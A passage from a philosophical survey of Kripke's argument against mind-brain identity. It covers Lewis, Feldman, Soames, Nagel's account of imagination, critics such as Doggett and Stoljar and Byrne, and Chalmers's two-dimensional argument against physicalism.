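A different state might have occupied the role, so the conclusion might have been false. Lewis agrees with Kripke that nothing could have failed to be itself. On Lewis's view, "pain" picks out different states in different worlds, just as "the inventor of bifocals" picks out different people.

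Lewis tested the analysis on two imaginary characters, a madman and a Martian. When the madman is in pain, he thinks about mathematics and snaps his fingers, and he has no wish for the pain to stop. The Martian reacts to injury as we do, but he has a hydraulic mind, and his pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. Lewis thought that a good theory should allow both of them to be in pain. But the Martian has no pain if pain is simply C-fibre stimulation, and the madman has none if pain is whatever plays the pain role in the individual concerned.

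Lewis's solution is that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the pain role in the "appropriate population". *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists his four criteria for choosing the population: it is us, the creature belongs to it, the creature is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind such as a species. For the Martian, the population of Martians meets all but the first. For the madman, the human population meets all but the third, so he is in pain because he is in the state that plays the pain role in most people. Human pain and Martian pain are then different physical types. Lewis still counts this as a type identity, restricted to a kind of creature.

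Oddly, this means that whether the madman is in pain depends partly on other people. If enough of them died, a different population might become the appropriate one, and his pain would then end even though nothing in him had changed. Anyone who thinks pain is a matter of how the sufferer feels will find this hard to accept.

Lewis also argues directly that "pain" is not rigid. He compares a time when you were in severe pain with a hypothetical situation in which some other state played the pain role, you were in that state instead, and everything else was as similar as possible. Lewis thinks you could not tell the two situations apart without laborious investigation. But if "pain" rigidly names the state that actually plays the role, you would not be in pain in the second situation, and anyone can tell severe pain from its absence.

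Pelman replies that the argument assumes the two states belong to different types. Kripke thinks that whatever feels like pain is of the type pain, so he can say that you would have been in pain in both situations. The argument works only against someone who takes "pain" to be a rigid name for the underlying state and also thinks that a different state could have felt the same. A physicalist can easily hold both views by treating "pain" as a name for C-fibre stimulation, as "water" is for H2O, while allowing that a Martian might feel just as we do.

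Pelman concludes that the dispute about rigidity cannot be settled. On both Kripke's view and Lewis's, "pain" picks out all and only the states that feel like pain, in every possible world. But this holds on Lewis's view only because he thinks that playing the pain role and feeling like pain are the same thing. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) does not deny that pain is a feeling, but holds that people who talk about how pain feels are talking about pain and its functional role. Soames 's example of beings who detect injuries by something like hearing pleasant music makes this doubtful. The music grows more intense with the severity of the injury, and the beings then behave much as we do when we are in pain. Soames is not confident that they feel pain. Lewis could answer that the pleasantness would have to make some difference to what they want or say, so the music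 would not play quite the same role as pain.

Even if Lewis is right about the word "pain", a dualist can restate Kripke's argument using "being in pain", which Lewis allows can rigidly designate a property that everyone in pain shares, human or Martian. On Lewis's analysis, someone has this property if they are in whatever state plays the pain role for their kind, so no physical duplicate of our world could lack it. This gives Lewis an answer to the zombie objection, but only because his analysis implies that an ideal reasoner could deduce from the physical facts who is in pain. A posteriori physicalists deny that anyone could deduce this, so they cannot give his answer.

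### Whether a pain could have been something else

Kripke thought it absurd that his present pain might have existed without being a mental state. Lewis more or less accepts that possibility, writing that the state could have failed to play its role and would then not have deserved its name. Pelman compares this to the presidency, since every president is a president but any of them might not have been one.

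Fred Feldman had built a reply to Kripke on this idea in 1973, as Double, in *The Inconclusiveness of Kripke's Argument Against the Identity Theory*, recounts. Let A be a particular pain and B the brain state that a physicalist identifies with it. Feldman accepts that B could have occurred without any pain, but not that B could have occurred without A. In the situation Kripke imagines, A is there too, but it isn't a pain. Feldman separates two claims:

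- □∀x (x is a pain → x has the property of being a pain)
- ∀x (x is a pain → □(x has the property of being a pain))

The upper one is trivial, but Kripke needs the lower one, which Feldman finds dubious. Soames similarly objects that Kripke fails to distinguish the claim that "pain" is rigid from the claim that each pain is essentially a pain. These claims differ, since "blue" is rigid even though most blue things could have been another colour.

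Kripke supports the lower claim mainly by appealing to intuition, and Double thinks the intuition is right. It is easy to imagine that, with different neural wiring, the same brain state might have accompanied a tickle. Feldman asks us to imagine something stranger, that this pain might itself have been a tickle. *On Fred Feldman's Physicalistic Objections* (2023) also defends Kripke, arguing that a pain's physical effects are not essential to it but its apparent location is, so a toothache could not have been a pain in the leg.

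In a more detailed example, Soames imagines that surgeons had given him extra "D-fibres", which counteract the effects of C-fibres. The same C-fibres fire this morning as in his actual headache, but he feels pleasure. That seems possible, but it seems less clear that the headache itself could have been pleasant. If the headache was essentially a pain, it was not the firing of those C-fibres. A physicalist could reply that the headache might instead be a larger pattern of activity that the D-fibres would have disrupted, since Soames's brain as a whole is in a different state in the imagined case.

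Double reduces Kripke's argument to two premises, that all pains are essentially painful and that no brain states are. Feldman rejects the premise about pains, but Double prefers to keep it and question the one about brain states. If some brain states are pains, then those brain states are essentially painful, and a person who seems to imagine one of them without pain is really imagining something that resembles that state. Double does not claim to know that this is so, only that nobody can discover everything essential to pain by reflection.

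This suits a physicalist who wants a necessary identity much better than Feldman's reply does, but it does not deal with zombies. If the painless lookalike differs physically from B, it may well be possible, and that is no problem for physicalism. But a zombie's brain state is by definition physically exactly like B. Physicalists have to say that such a painless state is impossible, and they still have to explain why it seems possible.

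### Whether two people with the same feeling can differ physically

If pain is C-fibre stimulation, two people cannot both be in pain while only one has active C-fibres. Many people think they can easily imagine such a pair. In *Blocking Kripke's Argument Against the Type-Identity Theory of Mind*, Gozzano (2022) doubts that they can, because he doubts they know what it would mean for two people to feel the same. Similar behaviour isn't enough, and a critic of the identity theory can hardly use similar brains as the standard.

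Gozzano suggests a test in which God swaps Thelma's pain with Louise's. If neither notices a change, their pains felt the same. But suppose that Louise can distinguish two intensities of pain where Thelma feels only one. After the swap, Louise might notice a change and Thelma might not. The pains are then the same by Thelma's standard and different by Louise's. Gozzano argues that nothing else could determine whether they feel the same, because there is nothing more to a pain than how it feels to the person who has it. He concludes that sameness of feeling is too unclear a notion to support Kripke's argument.

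This would be awkward for the identity theorist too, who needs a type of feeling that different people can share in order to identify it with C-fibre stimulation. Borderline cases also do not rule out clear ones. Thelma may have a migraine while Louise has no pain. Gozzano replies with Timothy Williamson's example of someone who feels cold at dawn and warm by noon but never notices a change. If people can be wrong about their own feelings, Louise may be in pain even though it seems to her that she is not. But Williamson's example depends on changes too slight to notice, and the difference between a migraine and no pain is not slight.

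Gozzano then considers a single person, and asks whether I could have had this very pain in a quite different body, or in none. He argues against Kripke from Kripke's own views that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg, and that a material object could not have originated from different matter. On these views, neither a robot nor a being without a brain would be me. I might have had "K-fibres" in place of C-fibres only if my parents' sperm and egg could have developed into someone with K-fibres, which Gozzano doubts.

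He may be right about this, but type identity is a claim about all pains, including those of other creatures. Gozzano grants that a brainless individual could surely be in pain and denies only that he himself could be that individual. That concession refutes the claim that pain is a type of brain state.

### Pains that nobody feels

Kripke says that there is no gap between pain and the feeling of pain. Soames agrees, but for a reason more favourable to physicalism. Heat is something we perceive through the sensation of heat, whereas a pain is itself a perception of injury to the body. There is no pain without an experience of pain because pains are experiences of a certain kind. The difference between appearance and reality is instead between the pain and the injury, since either can occur without the other. Soames suggests that "pain" may designate whatever internal state has the function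 of detecting injury and plays the pain role. If evolution had gone differently, some other fibres might have done this in human beings, so on this reading "pain" is not rigid.

Others reject Kripke's claim that pain cannot be separated from the feeling of pain. Armstrong thought that a pain and a person's awareness of it are two different things, so the pain could occur without the awareness. On a more radical view, pains are conditions of the injured part of the body rather than mental states. Ordinary talk gives this some support, because people say that they have a pain in the foot, or that a pain woke them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* describes an apparent paradox in which pains seem to be both physical conditions located in the body and private experiences about which the people who have them cannot be wrong.

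Most philosophers who write about pain reject unfelt pains, and many of them appeal to common sense. In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) tested this appeal in 17 studies with more than 1,600 native English speakers who had little or no training in philosophy. In one study, participants read about badly injured patients who become absorbed in a film or a conversation and later report that they had not been aware of any pain. Participants then chose whether the patients still had the pain but did not feel it, or had no pain. In another, a factory worker burns her hand, takes a painkiller, and shrugs when the doctor presses on the burn. Participants answered whether there was a pain in her injured hand at that moment. A third scenario came from George Orwell's account of being shot in the Spanish Civil War, when his broken arm did not begin to hurt until later.

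| Scenario | Participants | Share who said there was an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted patient | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally, "didn't feel it" | 67 | 67.2% |
| Sally, "didn't feel pain" | 88 | 62.5% |
| Sally, "didn't feel any pain" | 156 | 70.5% |
| Orwell's arm | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel nothing until after the battle | 57 | 70.2% |

Reuter and Sytsma changed the wording of Sally's case because "didn't feel it" might suggest that there was a pain to feel. They also repeated the scenarios with a seven-point scale, so that nobody had to choose between two answers. The average answer still leaned towards unfelt pain each time, though only 59.5 per cent of answers about Orwell's arm were on that side of the scale.

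These results count against the claim that ordinary speakers find unfelt pain plainly absurd, but they do not settle what ordinary speakers think pain is. People may use "pain" for an injury's effect on the body in some contexts and for a feeling in others. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* examines whether people think of pain as both bodily and mental.

Kripke's argument does not depend much on which of these is right. If "pain" refers to something in Sally's hand, he can talk instead about the *feeling* of pain, which Sally does not have until the painkiller wears off. The physicalist claims that this feeling is physical too, but it still seems that the feeling could have occurred without the physical state. Nobody in these studies had to consider whether a feeling could go unfelt.

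### Naming heat directly

Soames's main criticism concerns heat rather than pain. He denies that we identify heat by attending to a sensation and then naming its unknown cause. If he asks himself what he uses "heat" to refer to, he moves close to the stove and answers "To that". He refers to his dog Lilly in the same way, by looking at her.

Lilly is essentially an animal, but Soames needs observation to know that she is one, and he can conceive of her not being one. He says he is then thinking about Lilly, not about a robot that looks like her, so he is conceiving of something impossible rather than misdescribing something possible. He thinks the same is true of heat.

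Soames thinks identities like these appear contingent because we confuse two kinds of possibility. Something is *epistemically* possible if we can conceive of it and cannot rule it out a priori, but *metaphysically* possible only if the world could really have been that way. Soames (2006), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, credits Kripke with this distinction and regards it as an important advance. A physicalist can apply it to pain without having to find an intermediary between the pain and the person who has it. Soames considers Kripke's arguments inconclusive, but does not conclude that pain is a physical state.

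Double makes a similar point by imagining a stubborn opponent of the heat identity, who says he is not confusing heat with its effects on us and can imagine heat itself without molecular motion. Double thinks Kripke could only reply that heat *is* molecular motion, so whatever the opponent is imagining is not heat. The physicalist can answer Kripke in the same way. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* also treats heat and pain as analogous, and explains the apparent difference by our tendency to attribute a categorically different sort of property to pain.

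If Soames is right, heat is a counterexample to the rule that whenever we coherently conceive of something, some real possibility corresponds to it. But a dualist need not accept his account of what people have in mind. Whatever Soames is thinking about at the stove, something other than molecular motion could have felt hot. A dualist can say that this possibility corresponds to what Soames conceives, even if he isn't thinking of it, and that no such possibility is available for pain.

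Experiments on the word "water" suggest that Kripke's account of such words is also too simple. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) asked people about what Kripke would call fool's water, a liquid with all the familiar features of water but a different chemical make-up. In four experiments, people tended to think that the liquid is water in one sense but not in another. If "water" has both senses, then "water might not have been H2O" is true in one of them, and people may think it true in the chemical sense because they confuse the two. That would be another explanation of why the identity appears contingent, and it is quite close to Kripke's.

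The experiments do not show that the chemical kind could have had a different composition. A physicalist who wants an example of a necessary identity known by observation can stipulate the chemical sense of "water". The experiments also do not reveal a similar pair of senses that would explain away the intuition about pain. Even if "pain" sometimes means a bodily condition and sometimes a feeling, the intuition remains when we specify that we mean the feeling.

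Soames's explanation has more trouble with the fact that the impression lasts longer for pain than for heat. Nobody can know a priori that heat is molecular motion, even after learning physics. If the impression came only from confusing the two kinds of possibility, pointing out the confusion should remove the impression equally well for heat and for pain. But people who accept the physics soon lose the sense that heat might have been something else, whereas many physicalists who know the distinction still find that pain and the brain seem separable.

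Double would say that we are simply more certain about heat. We dismiss imagined counterexamples to identities we are sure of, and one day we may dismiss those about pain just as quickly. This probably explains part of the difference, since no identity for pain is nearly as well established. But if it explained all of it, physicalists who are confident that pain is physical should no longer have the impression that it could have been otherwise, and many still do.

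Kripke's contrast suggests another reason why the impression lasts longer for pain than for heat. Once we know that molecular motion melts ice and makes gases expand, physics seems to leave out only how heat feels, and we can put that down to the people who feel it. We cannot do the same with the feeling of pain. This would explain the difference even if Soames is right that nobody ever named heat by way of a sensation. Soames's distinction allows a physicalist to say consistently that the impression is mistaken, but it does not explain why the impression is so much harder to lose for pain.

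## Explaining the appearance of contingency by how we imagine

A physicalist who accepts Kripke's contrast between heat and pain can still try to explain why the link between mind and brain seems contingent by looking at how people imagine things. Thomas Nagel suggested this in footnote 11 of the title essay of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel 2024), which first appeared in 1974. The essay argues that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, because each experience belongs to a particular point of view and physical theories leave points of view out. In the footnote, Nagel supposes that someone has found a theory that explains why the link is necessary. That person would still have to answer Kripke by explaining why it appears contingent, and Nagel thinks he can see how to do so.

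### Perceptual and sympathetic imagination

To imagine something *perceptually* is to put yourself in a state like the one you would be in if you perceived it. If you imagine a toaster, you form an image rather like what you would see if a toaster were in front of you. To imagine something *sympathetically* is to put yourself in a state like the thing itself. You might imagine a toothache by summoning up a faint version of the ache. As Langland-Hassan, in *Imagining Experiences*, explains, this works only for mental states, because no state of mind resembles a toaster in the relevant way. (Nagel also mentions symbolic imagination, but makes no use of it.)

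Suppose that pain is C-fibre stimulation, and that someone tries to imagine the stimulation without the pain.

1. She imagines the stimulation perceptually. She pictures nerve fibres under a microscope, say, or a trace on a screen that jumps as they fire.
2. She imagines the absence of pain sympathetically, by calling up what it is like to feel comfortable, or to feel only a tickle.
3. Nothing in her picture of the fibres resembles a pain, a tickle or a feeling of comfort, so the picture seems to go equally well with any of them.
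4. She therefore has no difficulty holding the picture and the feeling together, and she takes herself to have imagined C-fibre stimulation without pain.

All of this would happen even though, by hypothesis, the pain and the stimulation are one state. Because her two ways of imagining that state are unconnected, she mistakenly concludes that she is imagining two unconnected things. Nagel's example reverses the case, so that we imagine the pain sympathetically and picture a nervous system without the associated brain state. He wrote that the link will appear contingent either way "because of the independence of the disparate types of imagination".

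Kripke explains the case of heat by saying that people imagine something that really is possible and misdescribe it. Nagel's explanation does not require any such possibility. According to Pereira (2024), in *Nagel's Explanation of the Illusion of Contingency*, Kripke distinguishes a possible situation from an impossible one, whereas Nagel distinguishes two ways of imagining a single situation. So the physicalist does not have to find something that feels like pain without being pain. The proposal also suggests why the impression of contingency is so hard to lose. Someone who learns more neuroscience can picture the fibres in more detail, but the result is still a picture, as unconnected with the ache as it was before.

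### Hill and McLaughlin on unreliable combinations

Hill (1997), in *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, built on the footnote to answer Kripke's argument against type identity, though only for sensory states such as pain. People do not ordinarily see brain states, so Hill included indirect perception, which allows one to imagine a brain state by imagining the reading on an instrument. Langland-Hassan thinks this is unnecessary, because neurosurgeons do see brain states, even if they cannot tell by looking what makes a state the kind it is.

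Hill also considered people who conceive of a situation by constructing a coherent description of it rather than forming an image. According to Pereira, Hill's explanation is that we apply the concept of pain to ourselves because of what we feel, and the concept of C-fibre stimulation because of theory and laboratory evidence. Nothing links the two concepts a priori, even if they refer to the same state, so we can apply one and withhold the other without contradicting ourselves. In 1999, Hill and Brian McLaughlin gave a similar account of why zombies are conceivable.

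Showing where an impression comes from does not show that it is mistaken, so Hill and McLaughlin added that combining perceptual and sympathetic imagining gives poor evidence of what is possible. Doggett and Stoljar, in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, discuss two of Hill's reasons for this. One is that such combinations are too easy to form. If you picture the words on this page while sympathetically imagining thoughts about functionalism, you will seem to have imagined that the words are thinking about functionalism. The other is that people have seemed to conceive of water without H2O, heat without molecular motion and gold without the atomic number 79, all of which are impossible. Each of these combines an everyday notion with a theoretical one, as does pain without C-fibre stimulation.

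Gordon Barnes objected in 2002 that this leads to a general scepticism. On his reading, which Pereira reports, Hill tacitly assumes that conceiving of a situation is evidence that it is possible only when its possibility best explains why we can conceive of it. Barnes thought that nothing we conceive about sensations would then be evidence of what is possible, so we could not even trust our judgement that a headache might have lasted longer. Hill had already answered that he rejects only a narrow class of judgements, those that people tend to get wrong when they lack the relevant scientific information. This protects the judgement about the headache, but it also assumes something a dualist will not grant, that pain, like water, has a nature science can discover.

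### Doggett and Stoljar's objections

Doggett and Stoljar distinguish two ways of responding to the appearance of contingency. Independent evidence for physicalism might outweigh it, or how the appearance arises might show that we shouldn't trust it. Nagel's footnote gives the second kind of response, and Doggett and Stoljar argue that it fails on any reading.

On the simplest reading, the two kinds of imagining cannot combine at all, so people only seem to imagine C-fibre stimulation without pain. Doggett and Stoljar compare the two kinds to belief and desire. Someone may believe that it is raining and want to be in Spain, but there is no single attitude ("delief", as they would call it) that this person takes to both. They raise three objections to this reading.

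First, it would rule out too much. We could not imagine the physical and mental facts both being exactly as they are, since that also takes both kinds of imagining. Nor could we imagine having our present feelings in a different body, or Hilary Putnam's perfect actor, who behaves exactly like someone with feelings he does not have. Philosophers standardly use the perfect actor to refute behaviourism.

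Second, imagining a zombie requires no sympathetic imagining. To imagine being blind, you leave out visual images. You do not have to picture darkness, which is probably a bad way to do it. Likewise, to imagine that everyone is a zombie, you picture the bodies and leave out feelings. Nobody imagines a colourless liquid by first imagining a coloured one, which counts against the objection that you must first imagine a feeling and then think "not like that".

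Third, there is no evident reason why the two kinds of imagining can't combine. You can imagine a lemon by sight and touch at once, and perceptual and sympathetic imagining may likewise be parts of one faculty.

Hill and McLaughlin hold that the two kinds of imagining combine, but not reliably. This version avoids the objections as stated, but Doggett and Stoljar think slightly altered ones still apply. The independence of the two kinds cannot be what makes their combination unreliable, because then we would also have to distrust someone who imagines hearing a smoke alarm through a closed door, where the sound and the door are independent images. And some combinations of perceptual and sympathetic imagining do tell us what is possible, as with the perfect actor.

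The charge of ruling out too much is weaker against this version. We don't need imagination to know that the world could be as it is. A type-identity theorist has already denied that we could have our feelings in a very different body. Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, says that a subject with an inner life like ours and electronic circuits in place of a brain seems conceivable but is almost certainly impossible. The perfect actor is a better counterexample, though Doggett and Stoljar admit that they simply assume his case refutes behaviourism. A physicalist could say that real people who fake or hide pain are better evidence against behaviourism.

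The objection about zombies is more damaging, because most recent arguments against physicalism are about zombies. Nagel (2002), in *The Psychophysical Nexus*, describes the zombie case in a way that keeps a role for the first person. On his description, we picture the creature from outside, then try to take up its point of view and find that it has none. Many people may do this, but Doggett and Stoljar's example of blindness suggests that they could skip the second step. Langland-Hassan replies on Nagel's behalf that a diagnosis can explain part of an impression without covering every case in which people have it.

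The third version concerns *what* people imagine rather than how they imagine it. It says that we should distrust any apparent possibility that mixes theoretical content, which we can check only with theory and laboratory apparatus, with everyday content, which we can check by looking or by introspection. Doggett and Stoljar reply that the perfect actor is again a counterexample, since it would take a camera or some other instrument to establish that his behaviour matches another person's down to the smallest twitch. Zombies are also a problem for this version, because it is unclear that the zombie scenario has any everyday content. Nobody could check by introspection that everyone is a zombie, since anyone who introspects is not a zombie.

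Doggett and Stoljar also dispute Hill's use of water, heat and gold. We did go wrong in these cases when we mixed the everyday with the theoretical, but the cases don't show that the mixing caused the mistakes. Doggett and Stoljar prefer Kripke's explanation, that people confused heat with whatever feels hot. Hill rejects it because he thinks we can normally know quite accurately by introspection what we are imagining. Doggett and Stoljar reply that some philosophers, persuaded by Kripke, now believe they cannot imagine heat without molecular motion. If Hill is right, these philosophers can and do imagine it, so his view also implies that they are wrong about what they imagine. Kripke's explanation also predicts that the impression of contingency will fade once we notice the confusion, as it did for Doggett and Stoljar with heat. On Hill's explanation, it should persist even for people who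 have learned not to trust it.

This is a serious difficulty for the argument from past errors. If Kripke has correctly explained the error about heat, its cause is absent in the case of pain, so that error gives us little reason to expect another one about pain.

Langland-Hassan himself objects to the distinction between the two kinds of imagining. An image of a beach ball resembles the state you would be in if you saw a beach ball, so by Nagel's definition you are perceptually imagining the ball. The image also resembles the experience of seeing a beach ball, so you are sympathetically imagining that experience. Every perceptual imagining meets both definitions in this way. Langland-Hassan concludes that there are not two separate kinds of act that could combine to make the link between mind and brain appear contingent. He thinks the link appears contingent partly because people use images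 in a way that attributes to experiences properties they lack.

The four steps about C-fibres require only an image of nerve tissue and an unrelated image of a feeling, though, so they do not really need the distinction. But a great many pairs of images are unrelated, and we do not usually conclude that we have been misled.

### Whether a psychological cause discredits an intuition

Chalmers makes this complaint against Hill and McLaughlin, pointing out that we also think of colours and shapes by distinct processes. There is therefore a psychological explanation of how we conceive of red squares, as there is for five-horned animals and silicon-based life, but nobody infers that red squares are impossible. "There will always be a cognitive explanation of a modal intuition!", Chalmers writes, and he adds that the same presumably goes for our mathematical beliefs. In his view, Hill and McLaughlin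 have explained why we can conceive of zombies, which is the easier task, but not why we should distrust the result, whereas Kripke's explanation for heat did both.

Doggett and Stoljar, who reject the footnote for other reasons, think this complaint is too hasty. Having a psychological cause does not by itself discredit an intuition, but some causes do. If you learned that zombies seem possible to you because of something you just drank, or because followers of Descartes had planted a device in your brain, you would have good reason to stop trusting the intuition. So we need to know what sort of cause the intuition actually has.

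Nagel argues in his 1998 lecture that we cannot test whether an experience is necessarily linked to its brain state by imagining one without the other. It seems to him that he, or a visitor from outer space with a quite different physiology, could have the taste of the cigar he is smoking while in some other physical state. But if the link is necessary, he cannot imagine the taste from the inside without putting his brain into a corresponding state, and he could not tell this from the act of imagining. He therefore knows in advance that the attempt would seem the same to him whether the link was necessary or contingent, so how it seems is not evidence for either.

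The brain's involvement in imagining proves little by itself, since people also use their brains to imagine the earth before brains existed, and there was such a time. Nagel's argument is about reference. When he says that he can conceive of "this experience" without the brain state, he picks out the experience by having it or calling it up. If the experience is the brain state, he has also picked out the brain state, so he has not imagined one without the other. As Nagel says in the 2002 essay, this shows only that the thought experiment fails to establish that the link is contingent, not that the link is necessary.

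This partly answers Chalmers. Perhaps red squares would have seemed possible to us even if they were not, but we have seen red squares. We also know enough about animals and horns to help us judge whether there could be a five-horned animal. Nobody has such independent knowledge about zombies, so if imagining a zombie is not evidence that zombies are possible, it is hard to say what would be. But the argument works only against people who rely on an attempt to imagine. Doggett and Stoljar note that the link might appear contingent for other reasons, for example because it is not a priori, or because people simply have a persistent belief that it is contingent.

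### Nagel's search for a new concept

Nagel thinks the link is in fact necessary, because what happens in the mind depends so extensively on what happens in the brain. Yet he says his view is "certainly not a form of physicalism", since he denies that a physical description of the world is complete.

He compares the concept of mind with two others. The ordinary concept of water leaves a blank for chemists to fill. The concept of a number does not, and we know without any research that the number 379 has no parents. The concept of mind falls between them, because it neither plainly excludes a physical nature nor plainly leaves room for one. The concept of sound was once in a similar position. Before the theory of sound waves, it would have been unclear what it meant to say that a sound has microscopic parts, and people could easily have mistaken this lack of clarity for impossibility. Sound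 was an easier case, however, because physicists could assign the way it sounds to the listener rather than to the sound itself, whereas an experience cannot be separated from the way it feels.

Nagel's example of a successful explanation is that of fire. People had long known that a fire in a small airtight space soon goes out, but their concepts of fire and air let them treat this only as a regularity. When chemists discovered that fire is rapid oxidation, they could see that it had to go out, because it uses up the oxygen it depends on. Nagel hopes for a concept of experience and the brain that would similarly let people see why neither occurs without the other. Defining a word for things that are both mental and physical would not be enough, just as having the concept of a ham sandwich, which covers both bread and ham, does not rule out bread without ham.

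Nagel has changed some details of his view. In 1998 he held that pain has three essential features: how it feels, its physiological basis and its functional role. By 2002 he treated the functional role as a contingent feature that helps to fix what "pain" refers to. In a lecture printed with the anniversary edition of the bat essay, he calls the view neutral monism or dual-aspect theory, and he still finds it promising. He admits that nobody yet has the concept it requires.

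An a posteriori physicalist can accept Nagel's account of the illusion without accepting any of this, but would still disagree with him about when to believe an identity. Nagel thinks evidence about causes may persuade us that experiences are brain events, but that we should not believe it "unless we can understand it". A posteriori physicalists think good evidence is enough.

### Whether imagining is evidence of possibility at all

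Nagel still regards conceivability as our main evidence of what is possible, and he tries to explain why it is misleading in this one case. If Byrne is right, we need no special explanation, because imagining is never a guide to possibility.

Byrne rejects the view, sometimes held by philosophers, that imagination shows us what is possible much as eyesight shows us what is actual. If you imagine a purple polar bear, you imagine that there *is* one, not that there could be one. In experiments on the Perky effect, people who are seeing an object think they are only imagining it. Byrne thinks they would be unlikely to make this mistake if imagining presented things as merely possible.

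He then argues that we can imagine things that Kripke thinks impossible. Kripke holds that a table made of wood could not have been made of ice. But if you saw a wooden table covered in frost at an exhibition of ice sculpture, you might well seem to see that this table is made of ice. Since imagining is so similar to perceiving, there is no obvious reason why you could not imagine the same thing. You seem able to imagine it even after learning that the table is wooden, just as you can still enjoy a film about a spider the size of an elephant after learning that such a spider would collapse under its own weight.

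Byrne suggests that imagination seems trustworthy because we often use it well. We may learn whether we could have carried a piano up a winding staircase by imagining turning it at each landing. This works because we limit what we imagine to what fits our knowledge of pianos and staircases. Without that constraint, we can just as easily imagine the piano turning into a butterfly and flying up the stairs. For pain and C-fibres, the relevant constraint would be knowledge of whether they are the same thing, which is the question in dispute.

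Chalmers has suggested that there is a more abstract kind of imagining that needs no image, as when someone imagines Germany winning the Second World War. Byrne doubts that this is a different kind. Someone might see that Germany had won by seeing Hitler wave from the balcony of Buckingham Palace, and one can also imagine seeing this.

But Byrne deliberately leaves aside the sense of "conceivable" that means only that a situation cannot be ruled out a priori. A dualist who relies on that sense does not have to picture a zombie or call up any feeling. A posteriori physicalists agree that zombies are conceivable in that sense, so they need a reply that does not depend on how mental images work.

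## The argument from two-dimensional semantics

David Chalmers built an argument against physicalism on this last sense of "conceivable", in which a situation is conceivable if nobody could rule it out a priori. He accepts what Kripke said about water, heat and Hesperus. In each of those examples, some real possibility corresponds to what we coherently conceive, and Chalmers relies on this as a general rule. A physicalist who says that pain is like water would then have to admit that the sort of world people conceive when they think of zombies is possible. Chalmers first presented the argument in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* states it more carefully and answers more than twenty objections.

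### Worlds taken as actual and as counterfactual

Suppose a world's lakes and rivers contain a clear, drinkable liquid that is not H2O but another substance, XYZ. Speaks (2018), in *The two-dimensionalist argument against type B materialism*, explains that there are two ways to take the question of whether the sentence "water is H2O" is true of that world.

We take the XYZ world as *counterfactual* when we hold fixed that the liquid in our own lakes is H2O and treat the XYZ world as a way things might have been. Then Kripke is right that XYZ is not water, and "water is H2O" is still true. We take the XYZ world as *actual* when we suppose that chemists have made a mistake and the liquid in our own lakes has been XYZ all along. In that case water is XYZ, and "water is H2O" is false.

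| "Water is H2O" | World taken as actual | World taken as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Our world, where the watery stuff is H2O | True | True |
| A world where the watery stuff is XYZ | False | True |

The middle column gives the sentence's *primary intension*, and the right-hand column gives its *secondary intension*. Words have intensions too. The primary intension of "water" picks out H2O in our world and XYZ in the other, while its secondary intension picks out H2O in both.

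A sentence is *primarily possible* if it is true in some possible world taken as actual, and *secondarily possible* if it is true in some possible world taken as counterfactual. "Water is not H2O" is primarily possible, because it is true in the XYZ world taken as actual, but it is not secondarily possible. Secondary possibility is the ordinary kind, which concerns what could have been the case. Physicalists mean this kind when they say that zombies are impossible.

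### Kinds of conceivability

Chalmers draws three distinctions among the things people call conceivable. A statement is *prima facie* conceivable for someone who cannot rule it out a priori on first consideration, and *ideally* conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. The denial of a complicated theorem is prima facie conceivable for most people, but not ideally conceivable. Goldbach's conjecture and its denial are both prima facie conceivable, because people can neither prove nor refute the conjecture by thinking for a while, but that is no reason to believe that both are ideally conceivable.

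A statement is *negatively* conceivable if a priori reasoning cannot rule it out. It is *positively* conceivable if someone can form a coherent idea of a situation in which it is true and fill in the details without contradiction. Whatever is positively conceivable is also negatively conceivable. Chalmers thinks the reverse holds too, but he does not rely on this, and he offers a version of the argument for each kind of conceivability.

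The last distinction corresponds to the two columns of the table. "Water is not H2O" is *primarily* conceivable, since we cannot tell a priori that it is false of our own world. It is not *secondarily* conceivable for someone who knows the chemistry and describes other worlds accordingly. Such a person can conceive only of fool's water. Secondary conceivability depends on what science discovers, so a physicalist could deny that zombies are secondarily conceivable on the ground that pain has turned out to be a brain state. The argument therefore uses primary conceivability, which depends only on a priori reasoning.

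Chalmers then proposes the principle that whatever is ideally and primarily conceivable is primarily possible. None of Kripke's examples is a counterexample. If we take as actual the worlds he used to explain why the identities appear contingent, such as the one where people see two different planets, those identities are false.

### The steps of the argument

As before, *P* is the complete physical truth and *Q* is some truth about experience.

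1. "*P* and not-*Q*" is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, it is true in some possible world taken as actual.
3. If it is true in some possible world taken as actual, then either it is possible in the ordinary sense or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is possible in the ordinary sense, physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Russellian monism is the view that consciousness depends on the inner nature of the properties that physics describes only from the outside.

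A posteriori physicalists accept the first step. Chalmers defends it against others by arguing that physics describes only how things are arranged and how they change, and that from such descriptions one can deduce only further facts about arrangement and change. An ideal reasoner could deduce *Q* only if the concept of experience were a concept of some structure or function, and he thinks it is not. The argument needs only a conceivable physical duplicate who briefly sees a slightly different shade in the background, not a full zombie. So Chalmers thinks Sydney Shoemaker conceded enough by allowing that physically identical people might conceivably see colours differently, even though Shoemaker denied that zombies are conceivable.

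The second step applies the linking principle to zombies. Balog, a physicalist, accepts in *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem* (2012) that zombies are conceivable and regards the inference from conceivability to possibility as the crucial one.

The fourth step follows from the definition of physicalism, provided that *Q* is a positive truth, such as that somebody is in pain, or that we add to *P* the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what *P* requires. This condition is needed because physicalism about our world allows that there might have been ghosts. Suppose *Q* were the truth that a particular stone is not in pain. A world with our physics and a ghostly pain added to the stone would make "*P* and not-*Q*" true, but physicalism about our world could still be true.

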